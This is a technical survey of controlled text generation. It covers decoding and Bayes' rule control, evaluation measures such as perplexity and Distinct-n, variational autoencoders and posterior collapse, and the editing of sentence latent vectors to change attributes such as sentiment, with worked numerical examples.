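# Controlling generated text through latent spaces, word embeddings and decoding

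## What it means to control generated text

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with a property, or attribute, chosen in advance. The attribute may be a positive sentiment, a topic such as sport, the absence of insults, or a format such as valid JSON, which programs use to exchange data. The model being controlled is called the base model, and most methods leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two requirements: the text has to meet the condition, and it has to stay as fluent, useful and varied as ordinary output. Each is easy to meet alone, since a model already writes fluently without control, and text can be made positive just by repeating the word "wonderful".

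### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token of the text so far with its embedding, a stored list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, or vectors, and the vector computed at a given layer and token position is called a hidden activation. The model also stores a vector called the output embedding for each token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it computes the dot product of each output embedding with the hidden activation at the final position, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next place in the text.

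Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three words, "great", "long" and "dull". Let the final hidden activation be (2, 1) and the output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The logits are then 2, 1 and 0. To turn them into probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

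Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for "great", 0.24 for "long" and 0.09 for "dull". Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that always taking the most probable token makes the text generic and repetitive. Plain random drawing, however, too often picks an odd word from the many improbable ones. The usual compromise is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "great" from 0.67 to 0.87. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other common settings, which restrict the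 draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold (top-p). All these settings adjust how random the text is, but they can't be used to choose a negative review over a positive one.

### The distribution to aim for

The probability p(x) that the base model writes a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Control means sampling from a different distribution, p(x|a), which is the probability of x among the base model's texts that have attribute a.

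To get from one to the other, take a classifier that gives, for any finished text, the probability p(a|x) that it has the attribute. The probability that the model writes x and that x has the attribute is p(x)p(a|x). Summing this product over all possible texts gives p(a), the share of the base model's output that has the attribute anyway. Bayes' rule then says

p(x|a) = p(x) p(a|x) / p(a)

and because p(a) is the same number for every text, p(x|a) ∝ p(x)p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(x) favours text that the base model finds natural, and p(a|x) favours text with the attribute. The three-word example shows how they trade off when the aim is a negative review and each word completes the text. The classifier's values are invented for the purpose.

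| Word | Base probability | Probability that the review is negative | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.14 |
| long | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.122 | 0.51 |
| dull | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.35 |

"Dull" is the most negative word, but "long" ends up more probable because the base model is much more likely to write it. Correct control changes the base model's probabilities only as much as the attribute requires.

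The rule is harder to apply to longer texts. A model writes one token at a time, so the rule has to hold at each step: the probability of the next token given the attribute is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if that token is chosen. Computing the second factor exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ten positions left to fill, there are 10^50 of them. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, interpret many existing control methods as different approximations to this sum.

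### Generate, check, discard

Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The base model generates a complete text x, and the sampler keeps it with probability p(a|x) or discards it and tries again. Each round has probability p(x)p(a|x) of producing and keeping x, so the kept texts exactly follow the target distribution, which is proportional to that product. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) states the general lemma, which holds for any acceptance probability between 0 and 1.

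The procedure needs many drafts when the attribute is rare, on average 1/p(a) for each text it keeps. In the toy example p(a) is 0.24, the sum of the product column, so it needs about four. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, the average is a thousand drafts, or 200,000 tokens for a single text of 200 tokens, and in more than a third of cases the first thousand drafts all fail. Requiring two independent attributes, each that rare, would take a million drafts on average. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) states the relationship more generally for single tokens drawn under a yes-or-no rule. The expected number of draws grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the controlled distribution lies from the base distribution.

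Even ordinary attributes can be rare in a model's output. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. A line counted as correct if it kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. The base model wrote no correct lines. That result is consistent with any success rate up to about 2 per cent, so rejection sampling would probably need at least fifty drafts per couplet, and possibly many thousands.

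### Matters of degree and hard constraints

For sentiment, politeness or toxicity, p(a|x) can take any value between 0 and 1. A reader or a classifier has to judge whether a review is positive, and either may be wrong. A hard constraint is a requirement that a program can check exactly, such as the presence of a word or the validity of JSON, so p(a|x) is either 0 or 1. Bayes' rule then simplifies to removing the invalid texts and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If one valid text is twice as probable as another under the base model, it should still be twice as probable under the constraint.

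The difference affects whether a method can guarantee compliance. A program can detect violations of some hard constraints in mid-sentence and forbid the offending token, which makes perfect compliance possible. Yang and Klein point out that topic and formality cannot be checked this way in an unfinished text. The same aim can be expressed as either kind of constraint. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests that starts with broad aims such as "express autonomy", narrows them to a manner of expression (the speaker makes decisions alone) and ends with a requirement that the answer contain the word "self-authored". This last requirement is trivial to verify, but an answer can meet it without sounding autonomous.

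### Where a method can act

A method can control generated text at five places. It can move the latent vector, the list of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses a whole sentence and from which it reconstructs the sentence. It can change the embeddings, the vectors stored for each token, to alter how the model processes or scores particular words. It can add a fixed steering vector to the hidden activations while the model is computing. It can raise or lower logits just before the softmax. Finally, it can work on whole texts, generating several drafts or revising one repeatedly and keeping what scores well.

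These places are connected, because an edit to a hidden activation affects the choice of the next word only through the logits. In the three-word example, adding (−1, 1) to the activation changes the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 1, 2, 3, and "dull" becomes the most likely word, with a probability of 0.67. The edit changes all the logits together, including those of words unrelated to the attribute.

Prompting differs from all five because the user supplies words and does not change the model's numbers directly. The weights stay the same, but the new context changes the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) therefore treats prompting as a form of activation steering that acts strongly on some tokens and barely on others. However, users cannot set the strength of a prompt's effect directly, and the model may not follow the prompt. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*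 (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced the requested reading level, out of three, in only 37 per cent of cases, close to chance. That model had no instruction tuning (training on requests and suitable responses), so the result makes prompting look weaker than it is. On three instruction-tuned models, Xu and colleagues found prompts more effective overall than edits to activations.

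Fine-tuning changes the model's weights before generation by training it further on suitable examples. It can be very effective, but each new attribute requires data and computation, and Yang and Klein note that the model also picks up unintended features of the training examples.

### The usual measures

Control effectiveness is the share of generated texts that a classifier or checker finds to have the intended attribute. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) averages the results of three classifiers because a single classifier can mislead. When a text should have two attributes, the score depends on whether one averages the two success rates or counts only texts that have both. One system in the comparison produced the intended sentiment in 60 per cent of texts and the intended topic in 87 per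 cent, an average of 73 per cent, but only 52 per cent of its texts had both.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, often a different one from the model that wrote it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_<t))

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t stands for the tokens before it. If the scoring model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Researchers use low perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, with the known drawback that unusual writing scores badly: Shakespeare's own second lines had a perplexity of 334 in Yang and Klein's test, against 44 for GPT-2's. Successful control can raise the figure too. In the toy example, scored by the base model, "great" has a perplexity of 1.5 and "dull" one of 11, though both are perfectly good English.

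Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. "The film was good the film was good" has eight words, of which four are distinct, so its Distinct-1 is 0.5. Four of its seven word pairs are distinct, so its Distinct-2 is 0.57. Repetition lowers Distinct-n but tends to improve perplexity, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In Lorandi and Belz's test of topic control, the system with the best perplexity had a Distinct-3 of 8.5 per cent, while the others ranged from 59 to 89 per cent.

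Overlap with the source text matters when rewriting a text, for instance to make a translation more formal without losing its meaning. The most common score, BLEU, computes the share of the output's n-grams, usually up to four words long, that also occur in a reference text, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Comparing the output with its own source gives a rough idea of how much content has survived, but it doesn't show whether the text changed as intended, because an exact copy of the source would score perfectly.

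### Why control and fluency belong in the same table

Most methods have a control strength, a number that scales the intervention, with zero leaving the base model unchanged. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes a common version in which the strength is an exponent on the attribute's probability, so that the method samples from p(x)p(a|x)^λ. At λ = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At λ = 3 the toy example gives "dull" a probability of 0.72 and "long" 0.28, so the word that was least likely under the base model is now the most likely. Raising the strength here increases the attribute by overriding the base model's probabilities, which reflect how natural each word is. In longer texts this often causes repetition or a drift in meaning, as *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) notes of earlier work.

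Stronger control sometimes fails to bring the text closer to the target style. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, added word statistics from *Don Quixote* to the logits of a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity was 43.4 at strength zero, fell to 21.1 at 0.1 and exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. The likeness to *Don Quixote* improved only at 0.1 and got worse at higher strengths. The method would seem to improve both style and fluency if results were reported only at 0.1, and would seem useless if they were reported only at the highest strength.

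A single measure can also rank systems in the wrong order. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, BOLT was the most fluent system, with a perplexity of 17.0, but its control effectiveness was 63.6 per cent. Prior CTG reached 92.6 per cent at a perplexity of 74.6. Half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative, so a system that ignored them would score about 50 per cent, not far below BOLT. Yang and Klein's own method raised the share of correct couplets from 0 to 44 per cent, while perplexity rose from 44 to 71. That seems a reasonable trade-off for such a demanding form, but readers need both figures to judge it.

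Xu and colleagues combine the scores for the attribute, for following the user's instruction and for fluency into a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 4, 4 and 0.5, for example, have a harmonic mean of 1.2 but an ordinary average of 2.8. A single number makes systems easy to rank but doesn't show which score was low. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) keeps that information by plotting a curve of control against perplexity, so that a reader can compare the toxicity of two systems' texts at the same level of fluency.

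## Sentence autoencoders and their latent vectors

A latent vector represents a whole sentence, whereas logits concern only the next token, so editing the vector is an attractive way to control text. Because latent vectors are continuous, one can average two of them or shift one slightly, which is impossible with discrete words. This works only if nearby vectors decode into related, well-formed sentences, which a plain autoencoder does not ensure.

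### Encoder, latent vector and decoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads a sentence x and computes a latent vector z, often of only 32 or 64 numbers. The decoder is a language model that receives z as an extra input, so the probability it gives a sentence is

p(x|z) = Π_t p(x_t | x_<t, z)

Training adjusts both networks until the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability.

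In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used a plain autoencoder to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points along the straight line between the two vectors. The results included "horses are to buy any animal" and "horses the favorite favorite animal". Training had covered only the points where the encoder placed real sentences, so nothing ensured that the points between them would decode to coherent sentences. A plain autoencoder also has no rule for drawing a new vector at random, so it cannot write new sentences without a sentence to start from.

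### The variational objective

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each sentence a region instead of a point. For each dimension the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a normal distribution q(z|x). The model draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and the decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from that draw. Training maximizes

L(x) = E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

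The first term is the reconstruction term, the average log-probability of the original sentence over draws of z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the sentence's distribution and a fixed one called the prior, p(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For normal distributions it has a simple formula:

KL = ½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

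A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes 0.82 to the KL term. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01, which specifies the sentence's position in latent space much more precisely, raises the contribution to 4.6. The term is zero only when the encoder outputs the prior regardless of the sentence.

If the model were trained on the reconstruction term alone, the standard deviations would shrink towards zero and it would become a plain autoencoder again, while the KL term alone would give all sentences the same distribution. Training with both terms pushes the regions together around the origin, so the decoder learns to produce plausible text from most vectors that the prior is likely to generate. To write a new sentence, one draws z from the prior and decodes it.

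The objective also has a probabilistic meaning. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, derives the identity

ln p(x) = L(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(x) is the probability of the sentence averaged over all latent vectors, and p(z|x) is the exact distribution of vectors that could have produced it. A KL divergence is never negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on ln p(x), which is too expensive to compute directly.

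Bowman and colleagues trained such a model on about 80 million sentences from e-books. This time the path from "i want to talk to you" to "she did n't want to be with him" passed only through grammatical sentences. The vectors mostly encoded the number of words and their parts of speech, with some information about topic. "The pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile" could lie close together, which makes sentiment harder to control. The model also reconstructed sentences loosely, turning "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time".

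### Posterior collapse

Training can produce a decoder that ignores the latent vector z. At first the vectors are mostly noise, and the decoder also receives the correct preceding words, so it reduces its errors fastest by predicting from those words. Once its predictions barely depend on z, any information in z adds to the KL term without improving reconstruction. The encoder's output then drifts to the prior for every sentence, and the KL term falls to zero. At that point z contains no information about the sentence, so using it can't improve the decoder's predictions. Since the decoder's output doesn't change with z, the reconstruction term also sends no gradient, the signal used to adjust weights, back to the encoder. Researchers call this state posterior collapse, and Bowman and colleagues encountered it in almost every straightforward training run.

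The objective does little to prevent collapse. In a collapsed model, the exact distribution p(z|x) and the encoder's output both equal the prior, so the gap in Felhi's identity is zero. The model therefore scores worse on the objective than another only if a useful latent vector would have improved p(x) itself, and a strong decoder may already be close to the best p(x) it can reach. In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) first trained the encoder as part of a plain autoencoder, so that its vectors were informative from the start. The model still collapsed as soon as they switched to the full VAE objective.

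In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue that collapse is more than a failure of optimization. In their analysis, collapse begins abruptly when the variance the decoder assumes in its output exceeds the variance of the data along its most variable direction. This criterion doesn't directly apply to sentences, because a text decoder outputs token probabilities and has no such variance setting.

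In Bowman and colleagues' experiments on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the latent vector carried little information even without full collapse. A plain language model had a test loss of 100 per sentence, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the sentence's probability. The VAE had a loss of 101, of which 99 was reconstruction and 2 was KL. Using the latent vector thus improved prediction by about 1 but added 2 in KL. The VAE's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the comparison doesn't establish that it was the worse language model, but the results show no benefit from the latent vector.

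The average KL also limits how much information the vector z can carry about a sentence x, as Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*. A KL of 2 is enough to pick out one of about seven equally likely alternatives (e² ≈ 7.4). Sentences in this collection average about 22 words, so the vector could indicate a sentence's rough type but very little of its content.

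The result changed when the decoder received no previous words and knew only how many it had produced. The plain model's loss rose to 135 and the VAE's to 125. The VAE's loss consisted of a KL term of 15 and a reconstruction term of 110, which was 25 lower than the plain model's loss. A KL of 15 is enough to distinguish among about three million alternatives. The encoder could evidently convey much more about a sentence, and did so when the decoder couldn't get the same information more easily from previous words.

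### Annealing, word dropout and a minimum KL

KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts at zero and rises to one, which gives the encoder time to become useful before the penalty applies in full. In Bowman and colleagues' runs, the KL rose sharply, fell as the weight increased and then slowly recovered. They also used word dropout, and reported that with neither technique the KL reliably ended at zero. In 2019, Li and colleagues tested annealing alone and several alternatives on the same collection. Their figures below are for latent vectors of 32 numbers.

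| Training method | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 100.5 | – | – |
| VAE | 101.4 | 101.3 | 0.00 |
| VAE, annealing | 101.4 | 101.3 | 0.00 |
| VAE, repeated annealing cycles | 109.0 | 101.9 | 1.37 |
| VAE, minimum KL | 100.5 | 99.9 | 2.96 |
| VAE, pretrained encoder and annealing | 97.7 | 99.7 | 1.01 |
| VAE, pretrained encoder, annealing and minimum KL | 98.1 | 92.6 | 10.95 |
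| Plain autoencoder | – | 70.4 | – |

Annealing takes almost no work to implement, but here it had no lasting effect, and repeating it in cycles produced a small KL at the expense of higher perplexity.

Word dropout instead weakens the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with a blank token during training, so that the decoder has to rely on z for what is missing. This also makes the output less fluent. When Bowman and colleagues kept every word, decoding random vectors gave stock phrases such as "no, he said". With three quarters of the words kept, the sentences became longer and more varied. With half kept, they began to repeat themselves, and with none kept, the output included "i i hear some of of of".

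A minimum KL, also known as free bits, leaves the decoder intact. It replaces the KL term with

Σ_i max(λ, KL_i)

where KL_i is the contribution of dimension i. Below the threshold λ the penalty is constant, so training gains nothing by removing the last of the information. One can also set a single threshold for the whole vector, but *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that a few dimensions then tend to dominate. Li and colleagues' tests agree: a single threshold left three or four of the 32 dimensions responsive to the input, while separate thresholds kept all 32 responsive. That sounds better than it is, because reconstruction barely improved until they also pretrained the encoder and annealed the penalty.

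The combination in the table improved both perplexity and reconstruction, but its loss on the VAE objective was worse than the collapsed model's (103.6 against 101.3), so a researcher who selected models by that objective would have chosen the collapsed one. The improvement was also modest in absolute terms. On short image descriptions, reconstructions had a BLEU score of 8.6 out of 100, against 1.8 for an ordinary VAE and 60.8 for a plain autoencoder. Someone trying to change one attribute of a sentence and keep the rest would lose most of the wording before making any edit.

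Prokhorov and colleagues tried to raise the KL by penalizing its distance from a chosen target, which worked with every type of decoder they tested. On children's books, raising the target from 3 to 100 increased reconstruction BLEU from 1.6 to 16.1. But the sentences decoded from random vectors went from plausible and repetitive, with several identical, to varied and incoherent. The researchers suspect a mismatch between training and use. At a high KL, the encoder places real sentences further from where most samples from the prior fall, so the decoder has had little training on the vectors it receives during generation.

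They also measured how strongly the decoder depended on z, using pairs such as "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". At a KL of 3, the decoder assigned higher probability to the grammatical version in 81 per cent of simple pairs, whichever version they had encoded. At a KL of 100, it did so every time when given the grammatical version's vector, but in only 23 per cent of cases when given the ungrammatical version's. The low-KL decoder relied on general patterns of English and largely ignored the vector, including any grammatical error encoded in it.

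### Changing the penalty or the vector

The VAE objective compares each sentence's distribution with the same prior, which *Implicit Deep Latent Variable Models for Text Generation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2019) identifies as a source of collapse. The average KL is the sum of the information z carries about the sentence and the divergence between the prior and the pooled vectors of all sentences. Only the second has to be small for random draws to resemble the vectors seen in training, so Fang and colleagues penalize only that part. On the Penn Treebank, the information in z rose from 0.8 to 12.2, but the method requires training an additional network to estimate the divergence.

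Wasserstein autoencoders use the same idea with a different measure of distance, computed directly from samples. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues, 2018) compared them with the alternatives on image descriptions. Perplexity in this table is measured on sentences decoded from random vectors.

| Model | Reconstruction BLEU | Perplexity |
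|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 86.4 | 146.2 |
| VAE with annealing and word dropout | 43.2 | 79.4 |
| Wasserstein, fixed vector per sentence | 84.3 | 104.9 |
| Wasserstein, random vector, light noise penalty | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Wasserstein, random vector, strong noise penalty | 47.6 | 62.5 |

The version with a light penalty keeps nearly all the content and comes close to the VAE in fluency, without annealing or word dropout. It needs the penalty because the encoder's noise otherwise tends to vanish during training, and the last row shows that the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. The comparison used short, simple sentences, so it provides little evidence about longer text.

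*Improve Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation with Discrete Latent Bottleneck* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2020) builds a sentence's latent vector from a learned codebook of 65,536 vectors. It replaces each of the encoder's hidden activations with the nearest codebook entry and averages the results over the sentence. The main version has no KL term, the penalty that pulls sentences towards a common distribution. Perplexity on Yelp reviews was 37.3, against 40.6 for an ordinary VAE with the same training time. However, with a single codebook and no preliminary training, the codebook collapsed and every input was mapped to the same entry. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues had to split each vector into two halves with separate codebooks. For writing new text, they suggest a variant that restores the KL term.

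Even an autoencoder that neither collapses nor loses content can have a badly arranged latent space. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) showed this with 500 strings of zeros and ones in five groups, where the members of a group differed in only some of their digits. An adversarial autoencoder, in which a second network pushes the pooled vectors towards the prior, reconstructed every string perfectly but mixed the five groups together in the latent space. The paper explains this by proving that, with a flexible enough encoder, any one-to-one assignment of sentences to vectors, even a random one, achieves the same best score.

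They addressed this with denoising, corrupting each input by flipping digits in the strings or deleting words in sentences, and training the decoder to restore the original. One corrupted input may come from several similar originals, so the decoder does best when those originals have neighbouring vectors. With this training, the five groups separated. However, which inputs count as similar depends on the kind of corruption. Deleting one word from "the food was good" and "the food was bad" can leave the same fragment, so training favours placing the two close together, even though a user who cares about sentiment may want them apart. Denoising also doesn't solve collapse, and Shen and colleagues warn that noisy inputs make a VAE's decoder disregard the latent vector even more.

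### Optimus and pretrained transformers

These experiments used small networks trained from scratch. For *Optimus*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built a much larger VAE from two existing transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used BERT, a model for analysing text, as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, then trained the pair on nearly two million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens.

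Optimus feeds the latent vector z to GPT-2 in two ways. The memory method turns z into an extra memory item for each layer, which the decoder can attend to like an earlier token. The embedding method adds a transformed copy of z to the embedding of every token. Like a steering vector, this copy is the same at every position, but Optimus adds it before the first layer and trains the decoder to use it. The memory method conveyed the content better, probably because it reaches every layer directly.

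Pretraining improved fluency. On the Penn Treebank, Optimus had a perplexity of 23.6 with a KL threshold of 0.05 per dimension, whereas earlier VAEs had scored around 100. But GPT-2 without any latent vector reached 24.2 after training on the same data, so nearly all the improvement came from the decoder. Raising the threshold to 1.0 increased the KL from 4.9 to 28.5 and the perplexity from 23.6 to 35.5.

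Li and colleagues credit pretraining with reducing collapse, and their figures partly support this. At the lowest threshold, the 32 dimensions needed a total KL of only 1.6 to leave the range where the penalty is flat, and the model's total was three times that. At a threshold of 0.5, the total was 15.7, almost exactly the sum of the thresholds (16), so the setting seems to have determined it. Later pretrained VAEs still used the older remedies. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into Variational Autoencoders* (2021) tested encoder warm-up and word deletion, and *AdaVAE* (2022) combined annealing with a single threshold for the whole vector.

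Sentences decoded along a path through Optimus's latent space change smoothly, for example from children looking at water to people playing soccer. Longer or more complex sentences remained difficult, which the paper attributes to the small size of the latent vector.

### Sentence-level latent spaces in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often uses these spaces to reduce the computation needed for generation. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compresses several consecutive tokens into one vector and trains a model to predict the next vector instead of the next token. The autoencoder still needs a weighted KL term, and dropout on both the tokens and the vector improved the results. Vectors of 128 numbers worked best. With 32, the representation was brittle, and much larger vectors risked recording irrelevant detail. Large Concept Models do something similar with whole sentences, according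 to *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026). The model in that paper predicts latent vectors only during training and generates text token by token as usual, so it doesn't need a separate decoder.

Some designs use more than one vector per sentence. *Dynamic Semantic Compression for Efficient Latent-Space Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a sentence into segments, each with its own vector, and builds its decoder from the last layers of an existing large language model. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) models the dependence between words in a sequence of latent vectors, and its decoder produces all tokens in parallel. Collapse usually happens because the decoder relies on the preceding words, which this decoder cannot do. Other VAEs can still collapse, and *λ-VAE* (2026) proposes a new explanation and another remedy.

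Other researchers use the compression for analysis. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) reduces sentence embeddings to five numbers to test what language models represent about grammar. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) still aims at control, using VAEs to build sentence spaces whose dimensions people can interpret and adjust. It reports that, despite proposals for more elaborate priors, most transformer-based VAEs for language still use a normal distribution because it is mathematically convenient and easy to optimize.

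## Changing an attribute by moving the latent vector

To rewrite a sentence with an autoencoder, researchers start from the sentence's latent vector and look for another vector that decodes into the same content with a different attribute. They have tested this mainly on sentiment transfer, which means turning a positive review negative or the reverse. The same latent spaces can also be used to generate new text with a chosen attribute, which is easier because there is no original content to keep.

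### Reserving part of the representation

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, divided a sentence's representation into a free part z, which works as in an ordinary VAE, and a code c that states the attributes to control. To change the sentiment, a user keeps z and swaps one value in c. The VAE objective alone doesn't make the decoder use c for sentiment, or for sentiment only, so they trained the decoder with two further terms:

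L = L_VAE + λ_c L_c + λ_z L_z

L_c = −E[ln q_D(c | G(z, c))]

L_z = −E[ln q_E(z | G(z, c))]

Training minimizes L, so L_VAE is the usual objective with its sign reversed. G(z, c) is a sentence that the decoder generates from a randomly drawn z and c. L_c is low if a classifier D, the attribute discriminator, recovers the sentiment specified by c from this sentence. L_z is low if the VAE's encoder E recovers z from it. If changing the sentiment also changed the subject or the tone, the encoder would compute a different z and L_z would rise. The weights on L_c and L_z were both 0.1.

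These losses can train the decoder only if gradients pass from the discriminator back through the generated words. Sampling a word blocks the gradients, because a tiny change in the decoder's weights either leaves the word unchanged or replaces it with another. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced each sampled word with an average of word embeddings, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. If the decoder gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, the discriminator receives 0.6 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.4 times that of "bad", which varies smoothly with the decoder's weights. During training, they lowered the softmax temperature towards zero so that the average approached the embedding of a single word.

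The model was trained on 1.4 million film-review sentences of at most 15 words. A separate classifier, about 90 per cent accurate, judged 30,000 generated sentences. It found the intended sentiment in 85.1 per cent of them when the discriminator had learned from 2,837 labelled sentences, 70.7 per cent with 250, and 70.1 per cent with only a list of 2,700 positive and negative words. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. A VAE that learned the code only by reconstructing labelled sentences reached 82.2, 67.9 and 66.0 per cent, so the discriminator added about three or four points.

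The evidence for the extra loss L_z consists of examples. With L_z, changing the code turned "the acting is uniformly bad either" into "the performances are uniformly good". Without it, "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun", which has the right sentiment but a different subject. Some pairs failed even with L_z, such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part" and "he 's a better actor than a standup". The paper doesn't measure how often unrelated properties changed.

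Another way to keep the two parts separate is to remove the attribute from z. In *Control, Generate, Augment*, Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020) trained a discriminator to predict the attributes from z and the encoder to make that prediction fail. If this adversarial training succeeds, the decoder has to take the attributes from the reserved code. On restaurant reviews, 91.1 per cent of the generated sentences had the requested sentiment. The model also controlled tense and grammatical number, and human annotators found all three attributes correct in 97 of 120 sentences. They judged only 79 of the 120 to be grammatical, complete and coherent, even though none was longer than 20 tokens.

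### Adding the difference between class averages

A reserved code has to be part of the model from the start. An offset needs only a trained autoencoder and some labelled sentences:

z' = z + λ(m_target − m_source)

Here m_target is the average latent vector of sentences with the desired attribute, m_source is the average for sentences with the opposite attribute, and λ is the control strength. Subjects, names and sentence lengths vary within both groups and should cancel out in the averages, leaving the direction of the attribute. Activation steering applies the same subtraction to hidden activations inside a pretrained model.

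The cancellation is complete only if the two groups have the same content on average. Suppose latent vectors have two coordinates, the first for sentiment and the second for how much a review is about service rather than food. Positive reviews in the training data mention service slightly more often, so the class averages are (1, 0.2) for positive and (−1, −0.2) for negative. A negative review has the vector (−0.8, 0.5). With λ = 1, the offset is (2, 0.4) and the new vector is (1.2, 0.9). The sentiment has changed as intended, but the second coordinate has also risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so the rewritten review may praise the service when the original complained about the food. This is called entanglement, where moving in one direction changes two properties. A smaller λ reduces both changes in the same proportion, so it can't separate them.

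The offset is also the same for every sentence. It would move a very negative review at (−3, 0.5) to (−1, 0.9), which is still negative. Raising λ enough to make that review positive would push milder reviews far beyond the positive average.

Small samples also add error. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) computes the offset from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. If each of 64 latent dimensions had a standard deviation of 1 within a class, the averages of two samples of this size would be about 1.1 apart by chance alone, which is more than half the length of the offset in the example. The paper tries strengths from 1 to 5 and reports only the best, with results about as good as those of LatentOps, a more elaborate method described below. It therefore doesn't show how quickly content disappears as the strength rises.

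Whether an offset works depends on how the autoencoder organizes its latent space. Shen and colleagues warn that in a poorly organized space, even a tiny movement can change the text unpredictably. They trained a denoising autoencoder without attribute labels and changed the tense and sentiment of sentences by adding offsets to their latent vectors.

### Following a classifier, or learning the movement

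A classifier trained on latent vectors makes it possible to adapt the movement to the sentence. One computes how the classifier's output changes with each coordinate and takes small steps uphill:

z ← z + η ∇_z ln p(a|z)

where η is the step size and ∇_z denotes the gradient with respect to z. *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation* (2019) repeats such edits on a single vector that holds attribute and content together. Editing can stop once the classifier is sufficiently confident, so a mildly negative sentence needs to move less than a very negative one.

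Following the gradient doesn't by itself avoid entanglement. In the two-coordinate example, assume that each class spreads equally in all directions around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier is then the logistic function of 2z₁ + 0.4z₂, and its gradient points in the same direction as the offset. This classifier gives the review at (−0.8, 0.5) a 20 per cent probability of being positive. Following the gradient until the probability is 90 per cent leads to (0.93, 0.85), so the second coordinate has again risen along with the first. The gradient's direction differs from the offset's only if the classes have a less regular shape or the classifier is more complex.

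As the 2019 paper notes, gradient edits also resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a classifier's prediction. The latent classifier may assign the target sentiment to an edited vector even though the decoded sentence's sentiment hasn't changed, so a separate classifier has to evaluate the text itself.

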